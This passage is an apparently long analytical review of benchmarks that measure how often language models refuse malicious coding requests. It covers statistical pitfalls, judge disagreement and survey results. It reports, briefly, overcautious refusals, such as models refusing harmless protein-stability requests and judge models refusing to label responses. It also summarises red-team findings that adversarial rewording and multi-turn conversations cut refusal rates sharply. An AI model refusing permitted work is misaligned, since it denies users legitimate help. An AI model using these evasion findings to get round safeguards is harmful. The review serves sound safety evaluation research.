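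The *β* terms are fixed effects, coefficients that apply to every model. The last four terms are random effects. For example, the regression treats each vendor's departure from the average as a draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. A family here means one generation of a vendor's models, such as Qwen2.5.

| Term | What it measures, other terms being equal | When the data can't reveal it |
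|---|---|---|
| Code | The change in log-odds from a general model to a coding model | No vendor in the survey has both kinds |
| Size | The change for each tenfold increase in parameters | Each vendor has one size, or keeps its sizes secret |
| Architecture | The change from a dense model to another design | Each vendor uses a single design |
| Date | The change for each later year | Each vendor's models came out together |
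| Vendor | How far a vendor's models depart from the average | The survey has very few vendors |
| Family | How far one generation departs from its vendor's average | Each vendor has only one generation |
| Prompt | How readily models in general refuse that prompt | Each model received different prompts |

The model term accounts for differences between individual models that the other terms don't explain. Without it, the regression would treat 200 responses from one coding model as 200 independent pieces of evidence about coding models.

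The exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio. In the invented example, vendor A's refusal rate falls from 80% to 70%, so its odds fall from 4 to 2.33, a ratio of 0.58. Vendor B's rate falls from 40% to 30%, a ratio of 0.64. A regression would estimate a single ratio of about 0.61 for both vendors, or a coefficient of about −0.49. The two 10-point drops differ slightly on this scale because a 10-point change alters the odds by a larger proportion when the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

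The table's conditions apply strictly when each vendor gets its own fixed coefficient. If A made only general models and B only coding models, the code and vendor columns would contain the same information, and the software would report an error or drop one of them. With random vendor effects, the software would still estimate a coefficient for code, but the estimate would depend on the assumption that a vendor's strictness is unrelated to how many coding models it makes, which is false in the invented example. Researchers can check this assumption by adding each vendor's share of coding models as a term, or by using fixed vendor coefficients and seeing whether the result changes.

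A coefficient also has no finite estimate when a group always refuses or never does, a problem known as perfect separation. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused every request to make a protein more stable, even for harmless human proteins. The odds of refusal were infinite, so Weidener and colleagues couldn't calculate an odds ratio for that type of task. Coding models that comply with every request for a keylogger would cause the same problem. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) regressed over-refusal on the model, the task, the wording and the persona in the prompt, and found that the model mattered most. Two Qwen2.5 models had a coefficient of −19.34 relative to Llama 2 13B, which implies that their odds of refusing were four billionths of Llama's. The estimate is probably this extreme because the two models hardly ever refused, which is a milder form of separation.

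Even a well-estimated coefficient for code specialisation combines the effects of everything vendors change when they make a coding model, including the instruction and safety data. Alibaba and Meta handled these data differently, and a single coefficient averages over such differences. Letting the coefficient vary by vendor would show whether these differences matter, but this requires several vendors that each have several coding models and several general ones.

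### What regressions on real models have found

Weidener and colleagues used a simpler regression, with terms for the type of task, the level of risk and whether the model came from Anthropic. The odds ratio for refusal by Anthropic's models was 21.03. If another vendor's model refused a request 10% of the time, that ratio would imply about 70% for Anthropic's, which is seven times as often, not 21. Because Anthropic's models refused every request at the highest level of risk, they repeated the analysis without that level and got an odds ratio of 12.91.

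That is strong evidence that Anthropic's models differ from the rest, but it doesn't show why. The regression has no terms for size, date or architecture, and a filter around the hosted models may have produced many of the refusals. The evidence also doesn't show that models from the same vendor generally refuse at similar rates. Weidener and colleagues found no clustering by organisation among the other models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

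Nakao and Takemoto found nearly the opposite. They fitted a mixed-effects regression to 45 open-weight models, with terms for log size and release date and a random effect for family, defined as a vendor's whole range, such as Llama or Qwen. Each standard deviation increase in log size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and each standard deviation later in release date with a rate 13 points lower. After they accounted for both, the estimated variation between families was zero. A second regression on all 12,150 individual responses gave consistent results.

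Taken at face value, this would mean vendor makes no difference among open-weight models of the same size and age. Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive because they had only four families. Age and vendor are also hard to separate in their sample. Its Llama models are versions 3, 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma models include generations from 2026. Llama models had a mean violation rate of 80.7%, the highest of any family. The cause could be their age or how Meta trained them, and a regression can easily misattribute the effect when the vendors' models overlap so little in age. The sample also leaves out closed models, whose median violation rate was 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open-weight ones.

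The evidence on size is mixed. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 70 models on harmful programming requests and found a weak negative correlation (−0.27) between size and harmful answers. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no effect of size on refusals of political content. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in that study was the most inclined to refuse outright, ahead of much larger models.

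Size can also change how a model words its refusals. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the share of refusals that contain an apology or regret rose from 14% in Qwen3-8B to 61% in Qwen3-32B. Across all the wording features in that study, the two Qwen models differed by 8.7 points on average, but Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models differed by only 2.4. A judge that relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry" would recognise more of the larger Qwen model's refusals, which would make size look more important than it is. A single size coefficient for all vendors would hide this difference between the Qwen and Llama families.

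Separating these factors properly takes far more models than safety surveys usually include. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) did this for capability, using scores from 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression included training compute, publication period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Researchers could use the same design for refusals, but they would have to test hundreds of models with the same prompts and judge.

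### How many independent models a survey contains

Models from one vendor share data, staff and safety policy, so they aren't independent evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are an extreme case. In RefusalBench they gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched trials, and their majority decisions were identical on all 141 prompts. Counting them as two models adds almost no evidence about differences between vendors.

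A standard formula estimates how many independent models a sample is worth. For *n* models, with *m* from each vendor and a correlation *ρ* between the refusal rates of models from the same vendor, the effective sample size is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

For 20 models, four from each of five vendors, with *ρ* = 0.6, the effective sample size *n*ₑ is 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 7. Adding a fifth model from every vendor raises this only to 7.4, whereas adding four models from a sixth vendor raises it to 8.6. If *ρ* were 1, the effective sample size of the original 20 models would be five, one per vendor.

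The correlation *ρ* between refusal rates of models from the same vendor makes averages across vendors less precise, but it makes comparisons between a vendor's coding model and its own general model more precise, because whatever the two share cancels out. If refusal rates have variance *σ*², the difference between two unrelated models has variance 2*σ*², while the difference between two models from one vendor has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is 0.6, the variance is 60% lower for models from the same vendor, and this reduction is the main statistical argument for paired tests of sibling models.

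RefusalBench shows how much these dependencies matter. When Weidener and colleagues allowed only for repeated use of the same prompts, the 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's odds ratio ran from 14.58 to 30.34. When they instead allowed for similarity between responses from the same model, it ran from 5.70 to 77.55. The second interval is about 3.6 times as wide on the log scale, as if they had collected only a thirteenth of the data. It is probably still too narrow, because it treats Anthropic's four models as independent. They also found that the variance between models was about three times the variance between prompts (2.70 against 0.85), which is a reason to spend a limited budget on more models before more prompts.

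Small panels of models can also suggest relationships that aren't there. When Wang and colleagues compared seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless agent records seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

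Testing on a limited number of prompts adds sampling error. If a model refuses half of 200 prompts, the standard error of its refusal rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. The difference between two such models, each tested on its own sample of prompts, has a standard error of 3.5 × √2 = 5 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±10. A gap of 8 points between a coding model and a general one would be within that margin. Reducing the margin to ±5 takes 800 prompts per model, and reducing it to ±2 takes about 4,800.

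The margin is smaller when both models refuse nearly everything. At a refusal rate of 95%, it is about ±4 points. It also shrinks when both models receive the same prompts, because a prompt that is easy to refuse then raises both rates. If the models' decisions on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 200 prompts give a margin of about ±7 points.

None of these margins includes error from the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined ratings from AILuminate, a general safety benchmark. Differences between the language models used as judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the ratings, and differences in how judges reacted to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Using the same judge for every model removes some of this error from a comparison, but not the part that depends on a model's style. Adding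 more prompts would narrow the reported margin without reducing that part of the error.

### Architecture and the measure of size

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block of a dense model's layer with several specialised blocks, called experts, and a small router picks which of them process each token. A state-space model, such as Mamba, replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads each token.

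These designs could plausibly affect safety. In a mixture-of-experts model, refusal training might mainly change certain experts, and the router might not choose them for an unusual request. A state-space model has to compress everything it has read, so a safety instruction given at the start of a long session might have less effect later on. Both mechanisms are guesses, and a difference in refusal rates between two released models can't confirm either, because the models nearly always differ in other ways too.

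The *Code Red!* survey ranks 70 models from least to most harmful. Mistral's Codestral Mamba, a state-space model, came 62nd, below Mistral's dense 7-billion-parameter model (48th) and its mixture-of-experts models Mixtral 8x7B (44th) and 8x22B (41st). Codestral Mamba is also the only coding model of the four; the others are general models. Its lower rank could be due to its architecture, its code training or the safety data Mistral used for it, and these four models alone are not enough to determine which.

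Mixture-of-experts models may also look unsafe for reasons other than their architecture. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* found that Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest refusal rate, about the same as that of OLMo 7B, a small dense model. The paper attributes Mixtral's result to a probable lack of explicit safety tuning rather than its architecture. Wang and colleagues' AgentHarm results fit that explanation, because all three Mistral models tested scored among the four lowest of 18, including the dense Mistral-Nemo at 0.35 and the mixture-of-experts Mixtral 8x22B at 0.24.

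Some newer models combine the designs. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, the outlier among the judges in *Code as a Weapon*, has Mamba layers, attention layers and experts. In RefusalBench it refused 2.7% of the main prompts but 89.3% of the plainly dangerous ones. It was the only NVIDIA model tested, so we can't separate the effect of its hybrid design from that of NVIDIA's safety training. To isolate architecture, a vendor would have to train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data, give both the same instruction and safety training, and test them without outside filters.

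Even then, the two models would need to be the same size, and a mixture-of-experts model has two sizes. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters in total but only 12 billion are active, meaning used for each token, and DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion with 37 billion active. The total determines how much the model can store, so it seems the better measure if refusing depends mostly on having learned what a keylogger is and why someone might want one. The active number determines how much computation goes into each token, so it may matter more if refusing depends on working out the purpose of a disguised request. Nakao and Takemoto give both numbers for DeepSeek V3.2 but use the total when they describe the range of sizes they tested.

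Measuring size by total or active parameters can reverse the apparent effect of architecture. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.5, and that every mixture-of-experts model in a survey has ten times as many total parameters as active ones. If a regression on total size gives mixture-of-experts models a coefficient of −0.3, the same regression on active size gives −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. Both coefficients are correct, because these models refuse less than dense models with the same total size and more than dense models with the same active size. A study that reports only one coefficient can make the architecture look safer or less safe, depending on which it reports, so researchers should publish both.

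## Surveys of many models from many vendors

A survey puts the same malicious coding requests to many models and compares how often each one refuses. In an early example from 2024, the RMCBench team tested 11 models with 473 prompts, and the models refused only 28.71% of them, as Young and Moody report. Three larger surveys followed in 2025, with 70, 29 and 20 models. All three include both coding and general models, but their results differ on which kind refuses more, and some of the published averages don't match the tables behind them. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the individual scores are out of date, but the reasons for the differences between surveys still apply.

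### Seventy models in *Code Red!*

Al-Kaswan and colleagues wrote their 509 prompts by hand. Of these, 155 concern malware, 165 concern copyright (removing watermarks, for example), and 189 concern unfair or dangerous uses such as biased code and attacks on machine-learning models. They discarded vague requests and those with both harmful and harmless uses. Only about three in ten prompts concern malware, so a model's overall rank is weak evidence of how it handles malware requests.

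They accessed the models through OpenRouter, which offers many vendors' models, and excluded any that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens. They sorted the responses into four categories: refusals, harmless information in place of what the user asked for, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one.

Three of the researchers independently labelled 1,000 responses. Their agreement was very high, with pairwise kappas between 0.91 and 0.95. To label the rest, the team trained a classifier on half of these responses and tested it on the other half. Its kappa with the human labels averaged about 0.82, which is good but below the agreement between people. The team had also tried using language models as judges, but some, including Google's Gemma 2, refused to label any response containing illicit material.

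The ranking starts with the model that had the smallest share of harmful answers without a warning. The 27- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 took the first two places. Both rarely refused and usually offered harmless information instead. Places 63 to 69 all went to models from the Nous and Hermes lines, which independent developers made by fine-tuning other companies' models. Nous Research says it trains its models to follow instructions without refusing on moral grounds. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also see a cluster among Mistral's models, but these range from 23rd to 62nd, more than half the table.

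Dolphin Llama 3 70B, whose developer removed refusals from its training data, ranked 8th, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which casts some doubt on the ranking. The ranking counts only harmful answers without a warning, so a model that complied with every harmful request but always added a warning would come first. Al-Kaswan and colleagues argue that a warning doesn't make a harmful answer safe, so ranking models by all harmful answers, with or without a warning, would fit their view better.

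#### Three coding models

The survey's first main claim is that coding models are no less harmful than general ones. It rests on three models: DeepSeek-Coder (20th), Google's PaLM 2 Codechat Bison (49th) and Mistral's Codestral Mamba (62nd). Their average rank is 43.7, compared with 35.5 for all 70 models. If someone picked *n* models at random from *N*, the standard deviation of their average rank would be

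√[(*N* + 1)(*N* − *n*) / (12*n*)],

which is 11.5 for three models out of 70. Three random models would therefore land at least as far from the middle as these did about half the time.

The three coding models would have needed an average rank of roughly 58 or worse, or 13 or better, to differ from the other models by more than chance could explain. The survey could have detected only a very large difference, so finding none is weak evidence that coding models are like the others. One of the three, Codechat Bison, also appeared to have an outside filter that cut off some harmful answers. The team counted those answers as harmless, so its score doesn't reflect the model alone.

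#### The correlation with size

The second claim is that larger models are less harmful. The correlation between size and harmful answers was −0.27, and squaring it shows that size accounts for about 7% of the variation between models. For refusals, the correlation was 0.21, so size accounts for about 4%. According to the abstract, larger models also tend to be more helpful, but the share of harmless, helpful answers had almost no correlation with size (−0.01).

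Even the 7% is uncertain. The calculation leaves out closed models whose size is undisclosed. If about 50 models remain, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.51 to +0.01. The team also seems to have used parameter count rather than its logarithm, which gives the few models with hundreds of billions of parameters a large influence.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues offer an alternative explanation, that organisations rich enough to train very large models can also afford to invest more in alignment. The bottom of their ranking gives some support to a similar explanation. Five of the seven Nous and Hermes models there have 13 billion parameters or fewer, probably because small models are cheap to fine-tune. But size can't explain why Meta's own 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model came 5th while the Nous Hermes model built on Llama 2 13B came 69th. Rank doesn't improve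 steadily with size within Llama 3.1 either, where the 405-billion-parameter model came 15th, the 8-billion one 22nd and the 70-billion one 30th.

### Three judges in MalwareBench

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, used the MalwareBench collection to test 29 models with 350 million to 671 billion parameters. According to their abstract, the models refused an average of 60.93% of plain requests for malware and 39.92% of the same requests after adversarial rewording, a drop of 21 points. Their tables give 61.12% and 49.65%, a drop of about 11 points. These two averages cover different sets of models, because the table for plain requests includes only 12 of the 29.

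Across the same 12 models, the measured change in refusals between plain and reworded requests depends on which language model judged the responses. The models refused 47.3% of reworded requests by Llama 3.3 70B's labels, 48.8% by GPT-4o's, and 64.4% by GPT-4o mini's. They refused 61.12% of plain requests, but the table doesn't identify the judge. Rewording therefore lowered refusals by 12 to 14 percentage points under the first two judges' labels, or raised them by 3 under the third's. A drop is much more plausible, but its size remains unclear.

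The judges also disagree about coding models. Going by their names, 15 of the 29 models are coding models and 14 are general. The following refusal rates are averages of each judge's figures for the reworded requests.

| Judge | 15 coding models | 14 general models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 46.5% | −2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 60.7% | +4.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 44.6% | −7.6 points |

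Whether coding models appear to refuse more or less often therefore depends on which judge labels the same responses. This kind of error varies with a model's style, and part of it comes from four of the coding models, CodeGen-Multi and three versions of StarCoder, which complete code and have no training as assistants. They often return text unrelated to the request. GPT-4o mini labelled 74% to 81% of their responses as refusals, while Llama 3.3 70B labelled only 27% to 40% that way. Without these four models, the difference shrinks to +0.8 points with GPT-4o mini as judge and is still −6.3 points with Llama.

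The team's comparison of the judges with three experts suggests that GPT-4o mini is the least reliable at identifying refusals. It seems to have disagreed with the experts in 26% of cases, nearly always by seeing a refusal where they saw compliance. GPT-4o disagreed in about 10% and Llama in 13%, with Llama mostly seeing compliance where the experts saw a refusal. Li and colleagues' table also corrects Young and Moody's review, which says that GPT-4o matched the experts' full labels on 80.33% of responses. The correct figure is 67.67%, and 80.33% is how often GPT-4o agreed with the experts on whether a response fell in the lower or upper half of the quality scale.

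#### Plain requests

Li and colleagues report that the coding models did better on plain requests, refusing 70.56% compared with 51.19% for the general models. The individual results in their table average 70.6% for five coding models and 54.4% for seven general ones, so the difference is about 16 points instead of 19. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is wide, from about −5 to +37 points. The general group's average is low mainly because of Llama 3.3 70B (25.31%) and Mistral Large (32.19%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also in that group, refused 76.25%, a higher rate than four of the five coding models.

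The remaining coding model, Code Llama 70B, refused 89.69% of plain requests and 76.86% of reworded ones. Only OpenAI's o1-preview did better on the reworded ones, with 77.29%. Li and colleagues credit the safety data that Meta reused from Llama 2. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama had the same kind of data and refused only 54.38% of plain requests and 48.37% of reworded ones. The rest of the gap might come from the larger model's size or from the different way Meta made the 70-billion-parameter assistant.

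Elsewhere in MalwareBench, larger models don't refuse more. Qwen2.5-Coder's refusal rate falls from 49.7% at 7 billion parameters to 38.4% at 32 billion, and all three judges found a decrease. Across the survey's 19 open-weight models, the correlation between size and refusal rate is −0.22, compared with +0.21 in *Code Red!*. Both correlations are too close to zero to establish whether larger models refuse more or less often. Judges also sometimes mistook the smallest models' irrelevant output for refusals, which makes the MalwareBench correlation more negative.

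The type of program requested affected refusal rates more than the size of the model did. The 29 models refused about 71% of requests for programs that knock a service offline, but only 38% of requests for programs that steal information, a category that includes tracking software. They also refused detailed requests more often than rough ones (66.70% and 47.49% for the 12 models given plain requests), perhaps because details make the harm easier to recognize.

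### MOCHA and requests spread over several turns

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on two sets of 200 prompts. The first set covers many families of malware, and the second contains only logic bombs, which are programs that lie dormant until a date or event triggers them. A model's score is the average of its refusal rates on the two sets, so logic bombs account for at least half of it. Any code or explanation that could help an attacker counts as a failure, even with a disclaimer.

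| Vendor | Models and average refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Pro 54.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 39.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 33.3%, GPT-4o mini 30.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B 49.0%, 7B 34.5%, 3B 32.0%, 1.5B 14.3%, 0.5B 8.3% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B 23.0%, Llama 3.2 3B 22.8%, Llama 3.1 8B 20.5% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 17.0%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 13.0% |
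| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B 15.8%, 1.3B 3.8% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 5.5%, Codestral 25.01 5.0% |
| Stability AI | Stable Code 3B 2.5% |

Amazon's model ranks first, and Amazon supported the research through a competition named after its Nova models, though Zhou and colleagues state that they worked independently. The lead over Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is 5.5 points, close to the margin of error for 400 prompts, so the ranking is weak evidence of a real difference between the two models even if Amazon's support had no influence.

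Refusal rates range from 13.0% to 54.5% for the closed models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for those that Zhou and colleagues class as open. The ranges largely overlap, but the closed models average 33.8% and the open models 18.2%. The open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder 14B refused more often than six of the seven closed models.

This survey also contains a real case of the confounding in the invented example with vendors A and B. Its nine coding models refused 18.4% on average and its eleven general models 28.0%, so coding models appear nearly 10 points worse. But the survey classifies all nine coding models as open, while seven of the general models are closed. That difference explains the whole gap, since the four open general models averaged 18.0%, about the same as the coding models.

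Size again has different effects in different families. Qwen2.5-Coder's refusal rate rises at every step from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder's also rises with size. Meta's three Llama models differ by at most 2.5 points, although the largest has over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. In MalwareBench, Qwen2.5-Coder's refusal rate falls between the 7-billion and 32-billion models, so it is doubtful that size has a consistent effect even within that family, though the two surveys share only the 7-billion model.

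The test set-up can also change how models rank. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on nine models with a system prompt that told them to prioritise safety and reject malicious requests. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B went from 14.3% to 28.5% and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 22.8% to 18.3%, which reversed their order. Many companies would add a short prompt like this anyway when they deploy a model.

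#### What several turns change

Refusal rates were lower in MOCHA's conversations than on single messages, by 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and 45.0 points for GPT-4o. The size of the drop doesn't identify the least safe models, because a refusal rate can't fall by more than its starting value. Stable Code 3B refused almost no single messages, so its rate could fall only slightly. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B had the largest drop partly because it was among the best at refusing single messages.

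Some of the drop may also reflect reasonable behaviour. An early message might ask for a program that lists the files in a folder, and a model should help with that. The testers want the model to stop once the purpose becomes clear, but under their strict scoring, help given before that point could count against the model. The testers also wrote the conversations in advance, whereas a real attacker would adapt each message to the model's last response. This would tend to make the measured drop smaller than the true one.

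### Whether a vendor's models behave alike

MOCHA's table suggests that buyers can learn a good deal about a model's refusal rate from its vendor. Vendor accounts for about 75% of the variance in refusal rates across the 20 models, well above the 42% expected on average if the models were randomly assigned to the nine vendors. Nearly 90% of the variation within vendors comes from Alibaba's five models, the largest of which has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest.

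The other surveys show less consistency. In *Code Red!*, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini models took five of the first seven places, while the three models from its older PaLM 2 generation came 49th, 56th and last. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which differ in release date and context length, ranked from 26th to 54th. If the survey had included only one of them, OpenAI could have placed in the upper half of the table or well into the lower half.

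The CIRCLE collection, from *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025), contains 1,260 prompts that ask models to run code that overloads a computer. Young and Moody report results for seven commercial models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the risky requests and its GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%, a gap far too large to be noise with that many prompts.

Whether the gap in refusal rates between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 makes "OpenAI" a meaningless category depends on how the gap is measured. One model refused 14 times as often as the other, but the difference is 6.6 percentage points, and both complied, or tried to, more than 90% of the time. Someone choosing a vendor would conclude that neither model can be trusted to refuse such requests, while a regression on log-odds would show a large difference between them, with an odds ratio of about 15. They are also different kinds of model, since only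 o4-mini works through a problem step by step before answering.

These results suggest that a vendor's models resemble each other when they are from the same generation and similar in size. A survey that gives each vendor a single score averages over differences between that vendor's models, which can be as large as the differences between vendors. In MOCHA, for example, one of Alibaba's coding models has a refusal rate of 8% and another has a rate of 49%.

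### Cisco's gaps and vendors' approaches to alignment

Cisco, a networking company that sells AI security products, ran automated tests on eight open-weight models, each from a different vendor. All were general models from 2025 or earlier, and malicious code was only one of several kinds of harm tested. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded 25.86% of the time against Google's Gemma 3 1B, the lowest rate, and 92.78% of the time against Mistral Large 2, the highest. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-message attacks by 73.48 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and by about 70 for both Mistral Large 2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

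Cisco infers that these gaps come from vendors' approaches to alignment. In its account, Meta and Alibaba have wide gaps because they concentrate on capability and leave developers to add safeguards, while Google and OpenAI have narrower gaps because they put more weight on safety. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the data don't support it well.

The eight models differ greatly in size. Cisco's main example of strong alignment, Gemma 3, has 1 billion parameters, whereas the three models with the widest reported gaps have between 32 and 123 billion. A very small model may lose track of a long conversation and fail to deliver what the attacker wants. If the test counts only successful attacks, that failure looks the same as resistance. With only one model per vendor, the results can't show whether a model resisted the attacks or was unable to carry them out.

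The vendors' own documents also fit the pattern less neatly than the explanation requires. Cisco lists Meta with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the developers that describe steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, and says that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral don't acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. Meta therefore belongs with Google when vendors are sorted by these documents, but with Alibaba and Mistral when they are sorted by the gap. Cisco places it in the second group by citing Meta's statement that developers are in the driver's seat on safety. That is a fair reading of Meta's policy, but Cisco presents it alongside the results, so a reader can't tell which group Meta would have been in before the test.

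The gap between multi-turn and single-turn attack success rates is also an awkward measure of alignment, because it shrinks if more single-message attacks succeed while the multi-turn rate stays the same. Mistral Large 2 had a multi-turn success rate of 92.78% and a gap of about 70 points, so single-message attacks succeeded about 23% of the time. If they had succeeded 80% of the time, the model would have been less safe, but its gap would have been only about 13 points. Cisco acknowledges that models with smaller gaps may have weaker defences against single messages. The multi-turn success rate is a better guide to how well a model resists attacks in conversation.

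Other studies show how much the gap depends on the test. A vendor can look careful or careless partly because of how many turns the testers use. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the average attack success rate rose only from 21.0% for single messages to 24.1% over several turns, but individual models differed more. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse, and a third of the attacks that worked on it in a single message failed when spread over several turns. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the difference between multi-turn and single-message attacks grew with the number of turns.

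Testing Cisco's hypothesis would require several models of similar size from each vendor, and researchers would have to classify the vendors' approaches before seeing any results. Until then, the firmest conclusion from the eight models is that a low attack success rate for single messages doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation.

### Where the rankings agree and conflict

A few models appear in more than one of the three large surveys, so their results can be compared. The MalwareBench figures are refusal rates on reworded requests, averaged over the three judges. The versions of GPT-4o and Mistral Large differ slightly between MalwareBench and MOCHA.

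| Model | Rank among 70 in *Code Red!* | Refused in MalwareBench | Refused in MOCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 61.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | – | 49.7% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 65.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 61.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | – | 20.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | – | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | – | 13.0% |
| Mistral Large | – | 29.8% | 5.5% |

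Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large rank last among the six models that MalwareBench and MOCHA share, and both also did badly over several turns in Cisco's test. The order of the other four differs between the two benchmarks. GPT-4o refused more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in MalwareBench, but over 15 points less often in MOCHA. The host's content filter may explain part of this difference. MalwareBench also tested a version of GPT-4o labelled "nosafe", presumably without that filter, and it refused 54.2% of prompts, less often than Claude, as in MOCHA.

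The surveys' results conflict most for Google. Gemini 1.5 Pro came 3rd of 70 in *Code Red!* but refused less than any other closed model in MOCHA. The four models that both surveys tested rank in nearly the opposite order. Scoring may explain much of this. Gemini models tended to offer harmless information instead of refusing, which Al-Kaswan and colleagues count in a model's favour, but a stricter judge might treat it as a partial answer to a malicious request. The prompts may also contribute, because those in *Code Red!* state harmful purposes openly, while those in MOCHA often disguise them. Finding out which matters more would require running both sets of prompts with both scoring rules.

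Zhou and colleagues gave nine of their models prompts from four collections older than MOCHA. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B refused all of the coding requests in AdvBench, 16.0% of those in RMCBench and 8.3% of those in MOCHA. All nine models refused at least 94% of the AdvBench requests, so AdvBench can no longer be used to rank them. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B refused more than Llama 3.2 3B on average across the four older collections (65.5% to 55.1%), but less in MOCHA (15.8% to 22.8%). The top three models and the bottom one were the same in both rankings. A survey can thus separate very strict models from very permissive ones fairly reliably, but the order in between depends on the prompts.

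None of these surveys includes a coding model from 2026. The newer tests described earlier don't compare coding models with general ones. Young and Moody's unpublished benchmark has only coding models, and the others cover protein design and hospital robots.

The surveys' average safety differences between coding and general models range from 16 points in favour of coding models to nearly 10 points against them. The 16-point advantage comes from MalwareBench's plain requests and covers only five coding models. The deficit of nearly 10 points comes from MOCHA when open and closed models are pooled, and it disappears among the open models alone. Results that include more models or compare similar ones are within a few points of zero. Together, the surveys are stronger evidence against a large, general weakness in the coding models of 2024 and early 2025 than against a small one.

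Code training could weaken refusals while vendors' safety data made up for it, leaving the average unchanged, so the survey's average doesn't show that code training has no effect. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B refused 49% of MOCHA's requests, but the survey has no general Qwen model of that size. To tell whether Alibaba's code training raised or lowered that figure, we would need to know how often the same base model would refuse after ordinary instruction tuning.

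## Comparisons between models built from the same base

Sibling models come from the same vendor and are built from the same base model, so they share its size, architecture and pretraining. None of these could explain a gap between their refusal rates.

A coding model and a general model built from the same base can differ in instruction data and safety training as well as in code training. If the coding model came out months later, the vendor may also have changed its refusal policy in between. Comparing them therefore measures the combined effect of everything the vendor did after the two models branched. That comparison suits a company choosing between them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of code training.

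Further training can move models built from the same base far apart in rank, even when it adds no code specialisation. In the ranking by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, Meta's own assistant built on Llama 3 8B came 32nd of 70, while two Hermes assistants that Nous Research built on the same base came 52nd and 66th. None of these is a coding model. Microsoft's two versions of Phi-3 Medium, which differ in how much text they can take in, came 17th and 27th. A ten-place gap between a coding model and a general model from the same base could therefore easily have nothing to do with code.

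### Five published pairs

Published results include few usable pairs of coding and general models built from the same base. *Code Red!* and MalwareBench provide two each. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) provides another, comparing Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama on requests for help with cyberattacks. In the table, a lower rank in *Code Red!* means the model gave fewer harmful answers without a warning. The MalwareBench figures are refusal rates on reworded requests, averaged over three judges.

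| Pair | Test | General model | Coding model | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat and coder | *Code Red!* | 18th | 20th | General, by 2 places |
| PaLM 2 chat and code-chat, 32k versions | *Code Red!* | 70th | 49th | Coding, by 21 places |
| DeepSeek-V2 chat and Coder-V2 | MalwareBench | 43.4% | 53.6% | Coding, by 10.3 points |
| Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Coder-Turbo | MalwareBench | 44.8% | 58.8% | Coding, by 14.0 points |
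| Llama 2 and Code Llama | CyberSecEval | Complied less | Complied more | General, by an amount shown only in charts |

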